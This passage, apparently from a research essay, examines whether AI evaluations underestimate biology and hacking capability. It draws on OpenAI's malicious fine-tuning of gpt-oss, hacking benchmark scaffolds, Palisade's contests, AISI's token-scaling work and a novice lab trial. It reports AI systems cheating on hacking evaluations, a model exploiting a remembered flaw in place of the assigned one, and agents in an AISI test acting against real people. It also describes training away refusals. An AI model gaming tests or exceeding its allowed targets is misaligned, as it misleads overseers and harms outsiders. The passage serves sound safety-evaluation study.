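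In the worked example, this means treating the biology score as if it could rise to 76.7. The bound holds there because the actor reaches only 55.9, but it would fail if the model's ceiling were higher in biology than in hacking. Someone also has to decide what level of biology capability corresponds to a given level of hacking capability. The commenter admitted that this conversion isn't trivial, but thought it would often give a bound that "isn't too scary". That was easier to believe in 2025, before OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. Assuming that the model could be equally capable in biology would now be alarming.

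The same commenter made an exception for bioweapons, writing that a decent amount of elicitation could quite plausibly produce much more uplift, meaning the advantage that a model gives people over other resources such as the internet. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would then be more dangerous than they seem. Someone can consistently doubt that models in general have a growing store of hidden ability and still worry about biology if reinforcement learning has mostly drawn out the abilities it trained.

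Another commenter doubted that scaffolds add much in coding. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, Claude Opus 4 scored 67% with little more than a command line and 74% with a fuller setup. The commenter also said that METR's own elicitation work in 2024 produced tiny gains compared with OpenAI's post-training. *Frontier Lag* draws almost the opposite lesson from METR's work, citing it as showing that differences in elicitation matter much more than differences between versions of a model on some agent tasks.

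Part of this disagreement may be about what counts as elicitation. METR tested the raw version of GPT-4 from before post-training and two versions that OpenAI released three months apart. The gains from elicitation look large if post-training counts and small if only the testers' scaffolds do. If the commenter is right about post-training, testers can't easily make up for a developer's neglect of a field by building a better scaffold, because the developer does the post-training, which is the most powerful part of elicitation.

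Others in the thread pointed to tasks outside coding, such as Vending-Bench, which tests whether a model can run a simulated vending-machine business, and the AI Village, where agents use ordinary computers to pursue open-ended goals. In both, models made mistakes that one commenter saw far less often in Claude Code. The commenter guessed that people had spent at least ten times as many hours on the scaffolding for Claude Code, a product that earns Anthropic money. Anthropic blamed a lack of scaffolding for many of the mistakes a Claude model made while running a small shop.

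The extra mistakes don't prove that anyone under-elicited the models. As one person replied, models may be worse at using a computer screen than at writing code, which is the low-ceiling case again. That person agreed that people put much more effort into eliciting coding, and the two disagreed mainly about how much ability was left to find in other fields.

Another sceptic thought that models failed mostly because they weren't intelligent enough, and complained that good elicitation often takes instructions written by hand for a single task, so the human does part of the work. That is also a reason to expect uneven results, because such instructions won't help much with other tasks, and people write them mainly for tasks they care about. None of these arguments came with biology results, so the thread is better evidence that informed people disagree than of how large the gap is.

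### Would threat actors do the work?

The strongest reason to doubt that uneven effort biases a risk assessment is that the lack of a market for a capability may hold back threat actors as well as developers. Criminals who learn to get more hacking ability out of a model can make money from it and sell their methods. Hardly anyone wants to make a pathogen, and those who do can't safely share methods.

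In the worked example, this objection removes most of the difference. If hackers add 5 units and a biological attacker adds 0.5, the gaps are 1.3 points for hacking and 1.9 for biology. The biology gap would be the smaller one only if the attacker added less than a third of a unit, about a fifteenth of what the hackers add. A lone novice might well add less than that. Someone who starts from the developer's 5 units and adds only 1 would reach 36.1, which is 4.2 points below the measured score, so the test would overestimate the danger.

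Barnett and Thiergart write that sophisticated actors may find it easier to pursue their goals directly than to spend resources on eliciting a model that isn't much better than their own experts. Heavy investment in elicitation could be worthwhile for these actors if the model exceeds human ability, or is cheap enough to automate work that used to need many people.

The objection is weakest for open-weight models, because the attacker doesn't have to supply the effort. One skilled person can remove a model's refusals or train it on biology data, then publish the result for everyone else. Scientists may also improve the same model for good reasons, and the developer can't withdraw it if new techniques make it more dangerous. The effort that matters is therefore all the work that reaches the attacker, which could be far more than half a unit even if the attacker does almost nothing. This is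 one reason to test such models under heavy fine-tuning before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in biology and hacking.

However, more effort can't bring out knowledge that a model never had. Developers who filter hazardous biology from the training data may lower a model's maximum capability, at least until someone trains the missing material back in, which takes good data as well as computing power. Redwood Research notes that fine-tuning on human demonstrations may need too many examples to work well, and calls its effectiveness "a messy empirical question".

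State weapons programmes are an exception to the argument about markets. A government can pay for specialists and laboratories without expecting revenue, and might steal the weights of a model it can't download. Barnett and Thiergart warn that evaluators may be unable to match a government's abilities, and can't easily estimate them because the relevant information is secret. But a state with trained biologists has little use for a model that coaches novices. The threat from states therefore gives evaluators more reason to worry about underestimating expert-level help, the kind covered by OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's CB-2.

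The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a continuing debate over whether dangerous AI capabilities mainly make existing experts more efficient or enable people with little prior knowledge. If experts are the greater danger, more of the relevant actors have the resources for serious elicitation, but more of the relevant capabilities also have lawful buyers. If novices are the greater danger, developers have less reason to work on the capability because it is less marketable, but the attackers are also less able to elicit it.

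Legitimate companies may do some of the work for both groups. OpenAI's free biology plugin already spares attackers some engineering, and better products for diagnosing failed experiments could also help them. These products are designed for scientists, so a novice may struggle to use them. Evaluators can include the products in their tests. The gap grows when the products improve but the tests still use plain questions.

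## What happened when one team pushed both biology and hacking as far as it could?

In August 2025, OpenAI measured how far extra work would raise the biology and hacking scores of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two downloadable models it was about to release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how they trained one version of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. They call this malicious fine-tuning because the developer does what a malicious user might do after downloading the model.

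Biology scores rose much more than hacking scores, but most of the rise came from removing refusals, which developers can do in an ordinary test. Specialised training achieved little in either field.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good software for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build a model like it from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the team used the training system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

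Few criminals have anything like that. Building some of the biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has, so the results are more likely to overstate than understate what a novice could do alone. But METR pointed out in its review of the study's methods that OpenAI's threat model left out people who start from a version that someone else, such as a biology start-up, has improved.

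### How the team trained the two versions

The team first trained the model not to refuse by rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on general science questions.

For biology, the team concentrated on web browsing, because OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing raised scores on biology risk tests. The team reused training data from Deep Research, OpenAI's product for long web searches, and added public and in-house sets of biology and chemistry questions. Early experiments showed that gpt-oss fell furthest short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team used o3, another OpenAI model, to plant errors in procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

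For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges of high-school, college and unclassified difficulty. The model worked in a terminal with security tools installed and could browse the web. Since many solutions to old challenges are online, the team blocked the sites that carried them, and saw no cheating. The team kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test.

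### Biology results

OpenAI still used three of the four main biology tests for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. The fourth requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Paper Notes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* summarizes the study and lists the scores behind its charts. Each column from "Refusals removed" to "Biology training added" includes the changes before it, and o3 was also tested with refusals removed and browsing available.

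| Test | Expert score | Original gpt-oss | Refusals removed | Browsing added | Biology training added | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | 20% | 0.0% | 62.5% | 66.9% | 71.5% | 72.0% |
| Know-how that rarely reaches print | 80% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 75.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 26.5% | 22.5% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Errors in scientists' own unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 25.7% | 32.2% |

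The original model scored zero on the long answers because it refused to write them. Once it stopped refusing, its score was three times the experts'. This comparison may overstate the model's advantage, because the expert score is approximate and an AI graded the answers against a rubric, which could favour longer answers.

On the know-how questions, the result depends on which experts one chooses. The 80% in the table is what a group of specialists scores when the most common answer among them counts as the group's answer. A single specialist at the 80th percentile scores 63%, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and gpt-oss beat that even before the extra training. (Wallace and colleagues write that the trained model finished one point ahead of o3 on this test, but the scores in the table and OpenAI's model card both put o3 ahead.)

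The model remained well below experts at finding errors in procedures. On published procedures, the median expert scored 42% and the fully trained model scored 28.2%. The whole effort raised the original model's score by only 1.7 points on that test and 2.7 points on the test of unpublished procedures, although the team had made training data specifically for this skill. Of the four tests, these two are the closest to what a laboratory coach does.

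Spending more computation on each question didn't help either. The team had the model answer know-how and troubleshooting questions many times and took the most common answer, but the scores stayed about the same.

### Hacking results

On the professional CTF challenges, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored three points below o3. The team didn't report scores on the easier challenges because it had trained the model on them.

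The team also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack from beginning to end. One requires breaking into an online shop and moving between several machines. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that some attempts succeeded with hints, but OpenAI's model card reports that none did.

A test on which every model scores zero can't detect a small improvement. If the training had taught gpt-oss to complete six steps of a ten-step attack instead of three, its score would still have been 0%. The ranges therefore show that the trained model was not yet a capable independent attacker, but they don't rule out that the training had some effect.

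The team tried other ways to raise the CTF scores. It trained gpt-oss on successful attempts by a predecessor of o3, and it had the model propose several next actions at each step and choose the best. Neither method added more than four points.

An attacker can also simply keep trying. The team estimated how many tries that would take by fitting this formula to its results:

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

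Here P(k) is the chance of solving a challenge at least once in k attempts, and p is the chance of solving it in one. The exponent α is 1 if every attempt is independent and lower if the model tends to repeat its own mistakes. To illustrate with invented values, if p is 20%, a model given twelve attempts would solve the challenge 93% of the time when α is 1 and 54% of the time when α is 0.5.

The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. An attacker searching a copy of open-source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

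### Why biology gained more

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding browsing. Neither could help much with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused a hacking test, so removing refusals couldn't raise its score. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

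In most of its hacking failures, the model wasted time on slow commands, struggled with its tools, dropped promising approaches too early or guessed the answer instead of continuing. These failures had little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so the team wasn't surprised that more CTF practice made little difference.

This fits the worry about uneven effort, since the kind of training OpenAI does for paying customers had probably left gpt-oss with little room to improve at hacking.

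However, the small gain may also reflect the limits of what the team tried. Its training data was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Its scaffolds were basic, and Wallace and colleagues cite earlier research in which scaffolds that track progress and delegate work to other agents improved results. Such scaffolds seem well suited to a model that gives up too soon. Other training could also raise scores in this period. OpenAI's score on a CTF test rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

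### What is left without the refusals

A helpful-only test already captures the gain from removing refusals, so the experiment supports the worry only to the extent that scores kept rising beyond that. The next table shows how much browsing and then biology training added to the helpful-only version's scores. It includes four outside tests that the team ran with SecureBio.

| Test | Gain from browsing (points) | Further gain from biology training (points) |
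|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's tests** | | |
| Long answers about biological threats | +4.4 | +4.6 |
| Know-how that rarely reaches print | +8.4 | +0.3 |
| Errors in published lab procedures | +3.1 | +2.6 |
| Errors in scientists' own unpublished procedures | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| **SecureBio's tests** | | |
| Knowledge for working with pathogens | +5.5 | −0.6 |
| Molecular biology methods | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Virology experiments that went wrong | −4.0 | −1.8 |
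| Expertise that few specialists have | +7.6 | −1.7 |

Browsing added 3.3 points on average, and the biology training another 0.6. The training helped a little on OpenAI's own tests but brought no overall improvement on SecureBio's. This may be because the team chose its training data with OpenAI's tests in mind. Many of these differences could also be due to chance, since the virology test had only 101 questions and the test of rare expertise had 70.

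Specialised training therefore helped biology about as little as it helped hacking. Once the refusals were gone, the clearest advantage for biology came from browsing, a marketed capability. OpenAI had built up its browsing data for a product and could apply it to biology with little extra work, which is an example of carry-over. Browsing would also be easy to include in a routine biology test, so only a test without it would miss that part of the gain.

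The biology training may still have been limited by its data. Much of it consisted of existing question sets, and the planted errors came from another AI model, which may not make the mistakes a beginner makes in the lab. Wallace and colleagues also don't say how they divided computing power between the two fields, so nobody can work out the gain per unit of computing power in either field.

Point gains on the two kinds of test aren't equivalent. All the biology scores above come from written questions, while the hacking scores come from tasks the model had to complete as an agent. Suppose a hacking challenge has ten steps and training raises the model's chance of getting each one right from 70% to 75%. Its chance of finishing the challenge rises from 2.8% to 5.6%, a gain of less than three points. The same improvement would add five points on a test that asked about each step separately.

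SecureBio gave the biology model some tasks to carry out as an agent, along with design problems and conversations with human testers. According to OpenAI's model card, SecureBio judged the trained gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3. But the team didn't train the model on laboratory work, and nobody tried to follow its advice in a wet lab, so the experiment can't show how much better it might have become at coaching a novice.

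### Halving the biology data

OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pre-training data, the text from which a model first learns, and had also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. If this had held the model back, an attacker might gain a lot by putting the biology data back in.

To check, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that does about as well on general tests of science and mathematics. OpenAI hadn't made the same cuts to o4-mini's biology data. The team removed o4-mini's refusals with the same training mixture it had used for gpt-oss. It expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but the two models scored about the same.

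Halving the biology data apparently did little to the scores, which suggests that attackers can't make quick gains by training on more of it, and that a developer can neglect it somewhat without its model falling far behind. But the two models may differ in other ways that hide an effect. A model can also often learn the same fact from several documents, so halving a dataset isn't the same as removing a topic. Wallace and colleagues suggest that restoring the filtered documents might add more than their training did.

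Stricter filtering seems to work, at least at first. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering the data for protein models selectively weakened the targeted abilities, but that fine-tuning may undo the effect. Those models learn mainly from biological data, so a general language model could behave differently.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside reviewers METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, who has studied AI agents that exploit software flaws, to criticise the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22, and OpenAI counts nine of those as adopted. METR's own table lists eight, and METR considers one more partly addressed.

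OpenAI would consider only changes from reviewers that it could make within 14 business days. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement and had to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its review. METR says its conclusions stayed the same, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper.

The review still improved the experiment. METR concentrated on the test of published procedures because o3 had beaten experts on the other three biology tests OpenAI was using, and a model that also passed this one might count as High. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again. OpenAI made the training data with planted errors in response to another METR recommendation. It rejected a proposal to let models choose the best of several attempts in every evaluation, because it expected little benefit.

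METR didn't get a clear answer about what counts as High. OpenAI publishes an indicative score for some tests, but doesn't say which of them a model must pass, or how many. It told METR that it makes a holistic judgement based on test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them.

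OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the trained versions of gpt-oss were below High in both fields. In biology, the model beat experts on one test and fell short on two. On the know-how questions, it beat strong individual experts but not the experts as a group. Without the criteria for High, outsiders can't tell how close the model came to it, or whether better elicitation, worth perhaps another five points, would have changed the decision.

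### Would a newer model give the same result?

No developer appears to have published a similar pair of experiments on a newer model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), from November, calls testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release, and cites as an example research that adapted models for misuse in both biology and hacking. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra describes a biology-only study of several recent open-weight models. Her team found that removing the safeguards, the step that had the largest effect on gpt-oss, was trivial and cheap, so an attacker doesn't need a seven-figure budget to do it.

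Removing refusals might now raise hacking scores as well. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a specialised hacking model that refuses security researchers much less often, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026). If the general model refuses many hacking requests, testing its ordinary version will miss some of its hacking ability too. That would reduce the contrast OpenAI found between the fields in 2025. Specialised training still has mixed results. The Next Web reports that the new model did worse than the general one at finding vulnerabilities and writing reports on them, which OpenAI attributed to shorter write-ups.

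Cyber ranges are no longer too hard for every model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes AISI tests in which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on a simulated 32-step attack. Repeating OpenAI's experiment could therefore measure improvements that would not have shown up on the 2025 ranges because they were too hard.

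General progress has also raised biology scores by more than the fine-tuning did. On SecureBio's test of molecular biology methods, browsing and biology training together raised gpt-oss's score from 47.9% to 48.8%. A year later, SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model that OpenAI sells, scored 60% without the Codex harness.

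## Are hacking evaluations themselves well elicited?

The worry about uneven effort assumes that hacking tests come close to showing what models can do. In 2023 and 2024 they often didn't, and other researchers got much higher scores by changing the setup. Testers now elicit hacking ability far better, but on long tasks, scores are often still rising when the test stops.

### Two early tests that scored models too low

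Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) ran each model at its default settings. Its tests of memory flaws gave a model a small program's source code and required it to reply with a single input that would break the program. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, objected that the model could not write out its reasoning or run the program. Their Project Naptime gave models a code browser, Python, a debugger and up to 16 steps.

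GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 100%, mentioned earlier, was on buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The 100% score took ten attempts at each flaw, but the extra attempts explain little of the rise. When Glazunov and Brand repeated the test with Meta's prompt, the model scored 20% with twenty attempts, compared with 71% on a single attempt with the tools.

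The gain on Meta's harder memory test is less impressive. The published rise from 24% to 76% is not a like-for-like comparison, because GPT-4 Turbo scored 16%, not 24%, in Meta's paper. Some of the test programs contained an unintended shortcut that made them easy to crash. After Glazunov and Brand removed the shortcut and made crashes easier to detect, GPT-4 Turbo scored 32% with Meta's prompt and 55% with Naptime, given twenty attempts each. With a single attempt, it scored 26% and 32%.

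Small details of a prompt could matter as much as the tools. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 26% on buffer overflows with Naptime and twenty attempts when the prompt didn't mention that the task was to exploit a flaw. With one added sentence saying so, it scored up to 72%.

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 high-school-level CTF challenges. The rise people quote on it, from 40% to 92%, compares different models on different sets of tasks. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 challenges in 2023. GPT-4o later solved 92% of 85 challenges, after the research group Palisade dropped 15, mostly because they needed internet resources that weren't available.

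A fairer comparison still shows a large gain. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) also reports Palisade's results with the original design on the same 85 challenges. GPT-4o solved 30% on one attempt and 50% within ten. With the improved design it solved 92% within five, so the new design added at least 42 percentage points.

*InterCode* (2023) noted that neither people nor agents usually solve a CTF challenge in one attempt. Yet the original design stopped the model after ten actions, sometimes when it had found the hidden string but not yet submitted it. The design also showed the model only its last five steps and cut off each output after 500 characters. Palisade relaxed these limits, installed common hacking tools and had the model write a thought before each command.

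Some of the 92% may come from memory. When Palisade told an agent to submit answers without solving anything, it got nine challenges right, although seven of those seemed easy. Memory would have helped the original design too, so it probably explains little of the gain.

OpenAI and Google were already selling models for programming when these tests came out. That commercial work had given the models skills without giving the testers good scaffolds, so hacking could be a marketed capability and still have a large elicitation gap.

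### Palisade's open competitions

In March 2025, Palisade invited anyone with an AI agent to compete against people in two hacking contests. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, wanted to know whether outside teams could get better hacking performance from models than a single organisation's testers. They offered $7,500 in bounties.

The first contest, AI vs. Humans, had 20 challenges over 48 hours. All involved code-breaking or working out how a program functions without its source code, and an agent could solve them on its own machine. Of the 403 teams that registered, 158 solved at least one challenge. The best agent, CAI, came 20th, in the top 5% of registered teams and the top 13% of those that solved anything. *CAI* (2025), a paper by the agent's makers, reports that it won $750 and was active for only three hours.

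The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, was an established event with 8,129 human teams and 62 challenges, which were more varied than those in the first contest. CAI came 859th, roughly the top 10%. The table shows four of the agents and how much work went into each.

| Agent | Work on the agent | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | About 500 hours | 19 of 20 (20th) | 20 of 62 (859th) |
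| Palisade's Claude Code | Standard product with a prompt for CTF challenges | 19 of 20 (21st) | 5 of 62 (2,496th) |
| Imperturbable | 17 hours | 19 of 20 (33rd) | Did not enter |
| Palisade's older agent | The InterCode-CTF design | 14 of 20 (66th) | 2 of 62 (3,199th) |

Palisade had set the difficulty of the first contest by running its older agent on similar challenges, and expected AI to solve about half. Four of the seven agents solved 19 out of 20. Petrov and Volkov see this as evidence of the power of crowdsourcing, but the table only partly supports that. The older agent solved 14 challenges instead of the expected ten, so a poor forecast of the difficulty accounts for nearly half of the surprise. Palisade also matched CAI's score with Claude Code, which Anthropic sells to programmers. A tester with no special skill at building scaffolds could have used the same product. Biology testers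 still had to build most of their own tools at the time.

The second contest is better evidence that in-house testing can fail. About two-thirds of its challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, and Palisade hadn't designed its setup for that. Palisade's Claude Code agent solved a quarter as many challenges as CAI. If Palisade had been the only tester, it might have attributed the low score to the model.

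Even CAI's results are a lower bound. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build AI hacking tools, and none accepted, though CAI's makers came forward on their own. Firms with the best tools may have little to gain from showing them in public.

Less skilled people may get less out of a model than these teams did. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied people who used AI help in a live CTF contest and found that the main bottleneck was often the players' poor prompts and missing context, not the model's reasoning. A good hacking test may therefore overstate what the model can do for an unskilled attacker.

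### More computing power per attempt

An attacker who can't write good prompts can still pay for more computation. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments AISI ran in early 2026 alongside Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability. Recent models benefited from 10 to 50 times as many tokens as hacking tests usually allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit per attempt rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

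Success rose by about the same amount each time the number of tokens doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If that trend continued, 500 million tokens would raise the rate to about 48%. AISI's most expensive runs at 50 million tokens cost less than $60. At the same prices, an attempt ten times as long would cost less than $600, which a criminal who expects to make money could easily afford.

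Larger token budgets help most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete 80% of hacking tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they could complete 80% of tasks that take a person about 14 hours. A human expert needs about 20 hours to break into one of AISI's simulated company networks, and no model did it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

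AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated networks. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no technical skill to get them. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview with 100 million tokens, its performance was still rising at the limit.

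AISI expects extra computation to help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running an attack to see if it succeeds. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. In 2025, OpenAI similarly found that having gpt-oss answer biology questions many times did not improve its scores.

A small token budget may therefore hide more capability in hacking than in written biology questions, the opposite of what uneven effort would lead us to expect. Biology tasks that a model can check with software, such as some protein design, may behave more like hacking. Coaching a novice is probably different, because the feedback is slow and unreliable.

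### What developers and outside testers measure now

OpenAI retired its older CTF test before GPT-6 Astra because models were scoring too close to full marks. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on four of the newer tests. Irregular ran the last two, without access to the public internet.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 compiled programs function, with four attempts at each | 68.7% | 99.2% |
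| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 pieces of software like those in OpenAI's internal systems | 4.5% | 45.5% |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware (226 challenges) | 15% | 38% |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks (10 challenges, solved at least once) | 60% | 90% |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to turn each of 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into an attack. A perfect score doesn't show how much harder a task the model could have managed.

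Memory may also have raised that score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a set of 869 known flaws, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The test's rules are stricter than anything an attacker faces. A model gets no credit for breaking in through a flaw other than the one being tested, and it can't go online or install software. OpenAI uses these restrictions to prevent cheating and make escapes harder, but they may also make the score understate the model's ability.

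Without such rules, hacking scores can be too high. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Some of the gain from a better scaffold or a longer run could come from a model finding more ways to cheat, so testers need to check how the model reached each answer.

Outside testers and OpenAI's experts got different results on the best-protected software. Irregular found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw it make no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In OpenAI's tests, where Astra had web access and subordinate agents, it broke into a hardened operating system as well as the browser described earlier. The targets differed, so the setup may not fully explain the difference in results. Still, someone who had seen only Irregular's results could have concluded that Astra could not break into fully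 hardened targets.

OpenAI's test may also have understated what Astra can do with help. The experts could not suggest ideas or steer the model away from dead ends, as security researchers usually do. OpenAI wanted to know what the model could do alone, but a skilled attacker would have no reason to withhold that help.

Anthropic ran most of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in-house. They include ExploitBench, ExploitGym, a search for flaws in open-source software and a test on Firefox 147. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across its hacking tests.

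Figures for an earlier model in the series show how quickly models can approach the maximum score on such tests. *Overview*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a success rate of 84% on the Firefox test, compared with 15.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved every challenge in Cybench, an older CTF benchmark. The same site's *Section 3* describes the setup as an agentic harness with minimal human steering. A much simpler setup might have missed much of this capability, but the gap between the two Claude models suggests that most of the improvement came from the newer model itself.

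### Does real use expose missed capability?

Hacking tests get corrected partly because other people can repeat them. Naptime appeared about two months after CyberSecEval 2, and Palisade's result came 16 months after the release of InterCode-CTF. OpenAI has not published its questions about biology know-how that rarely appears in print. Keeping them private stops models from learning the answers, but it also prevents outside teams from showing that a better setup would raise the score.

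Defensive work provides another check. When Glazunov and Brand published Naptime in June 2024, they thought models still needed substantial progress before being able to help security researchers in their daily work. By November, its successor, Big Sleep, had used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find a previously unknown flaw in the widely used database software SQLite, as Willison (2024) recounts. A program's maintainers can confirm such a flaw by running the attack, so such discoveries are hard to dismiss.

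Accidents have also revealed what models can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported on July 9 that Sol had been unable to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. Fortune (2026) reports that Sol was involved in that month's break-in at Hugging Face, along with an unreleased model that played a key role. The break-in showed what OpenAI's models could do to a real company, though it doesn't disprove the earlier finding, because Hugging Face may not have counted as a hardened target and Sol didn't act alone. In a separate incident, agents in one of AISI's routine hacking tests took sustained action against real people and organisations.

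Even these corrections can come late. OpenAI didn't learn of the Hugging Face break-in until a week later. AISI estimates that the best downloadable models are only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. Big Sleep's discovery came about seven months after CyberSecEval 2. A similar delay now could give attackers a comparable model of their own before anyone corrected the test.

A lack of attacks is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that language models were good at writing phishing emails, yet the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. Writing the emails may never have been what limited attackers.

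Biology has fewer of these checks. Scientists who use a model to diagnose failed experiments will notice when it improves, and companies can test its protein designs, but their experience reveals little about how well it can coach novices towards making a pathogen. That use has no lawful customers who would notice a mistaken test. People who try it in secret won't publish their failures, and a capability the test missed may come to light only through an attack. Unless researchers run trials with harmless organisms, a mistaken biology test could go uncorrected for much longer than a mistaken hacking test.

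### How large is the remaining gap?

The hacking gap depends heavily on whose test is used. OpenAI let Astra work on the browser for 41 hours in total, using the same Codex product that customers have. An unskilled attacker would probably get little more out of the model than OpenAI did, but a skilled one could add human judgement, and a richer one could pay for more attempts. Tests with a small token budget miss much more of what a model can do. On AISI's figures, a tester who stopped at 2.5 million tokens would conclude that the best models could manage two-hour tasks when they could manage 14-hour ones.

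This makes the worry about uneven effort less convincing as a claim about the size of the gaps. The earlier worked example assumed a gap of 1.3 points in hacking and 15.6 in biology, but the hacking gap can be large even after years of commercial work on coding. The part of the hacking gap that more computation can close may well be larger than the same part of the biology gap.

The gap between measured and achievable performance is easier to estimate for hacking than for coaching novices, though. A tester can raise the budget, check whether the hacking score is still rising and estimate what an attacker would gain by spending another few hundred dollars. No similar curve of score against budget exists for coaching novices, so the gap there could be smaller than in hacking or much larger.

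Failing to detect some of a model's capability also matters less when the model already has the highest risk rating. OpenAI treats Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, so a higher hacking score wouldn't change its rating. The model is one level lower in biology, where a test that missed enough capability could still lead OpenAI to choose the wrong safeguards.

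## What do biology trials show about capability that tests miss?

To test a model's laboratory coaching as directly as they test its hacking, researchers have to put untrained people in a laboratory with the model and count how many finish the work. They have published very few such trials, and in the largest, mid-2025 models gave novices little measurable help.

The Virology Capabilities Test asks about virology experiments that went wrong. METR (2026) recounts that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was doing better on it than 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities. Judging by the trial results, the test seems to have overstated how much a model could help a beginner.

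### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour lesson in using language models. Then 77 people were randomly assigned to have access to both models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone.

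Participants who were given models could use the latest ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, and switch between them. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked requests can't explain much of the result, although the models may still have refused some questions because of their training.

Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

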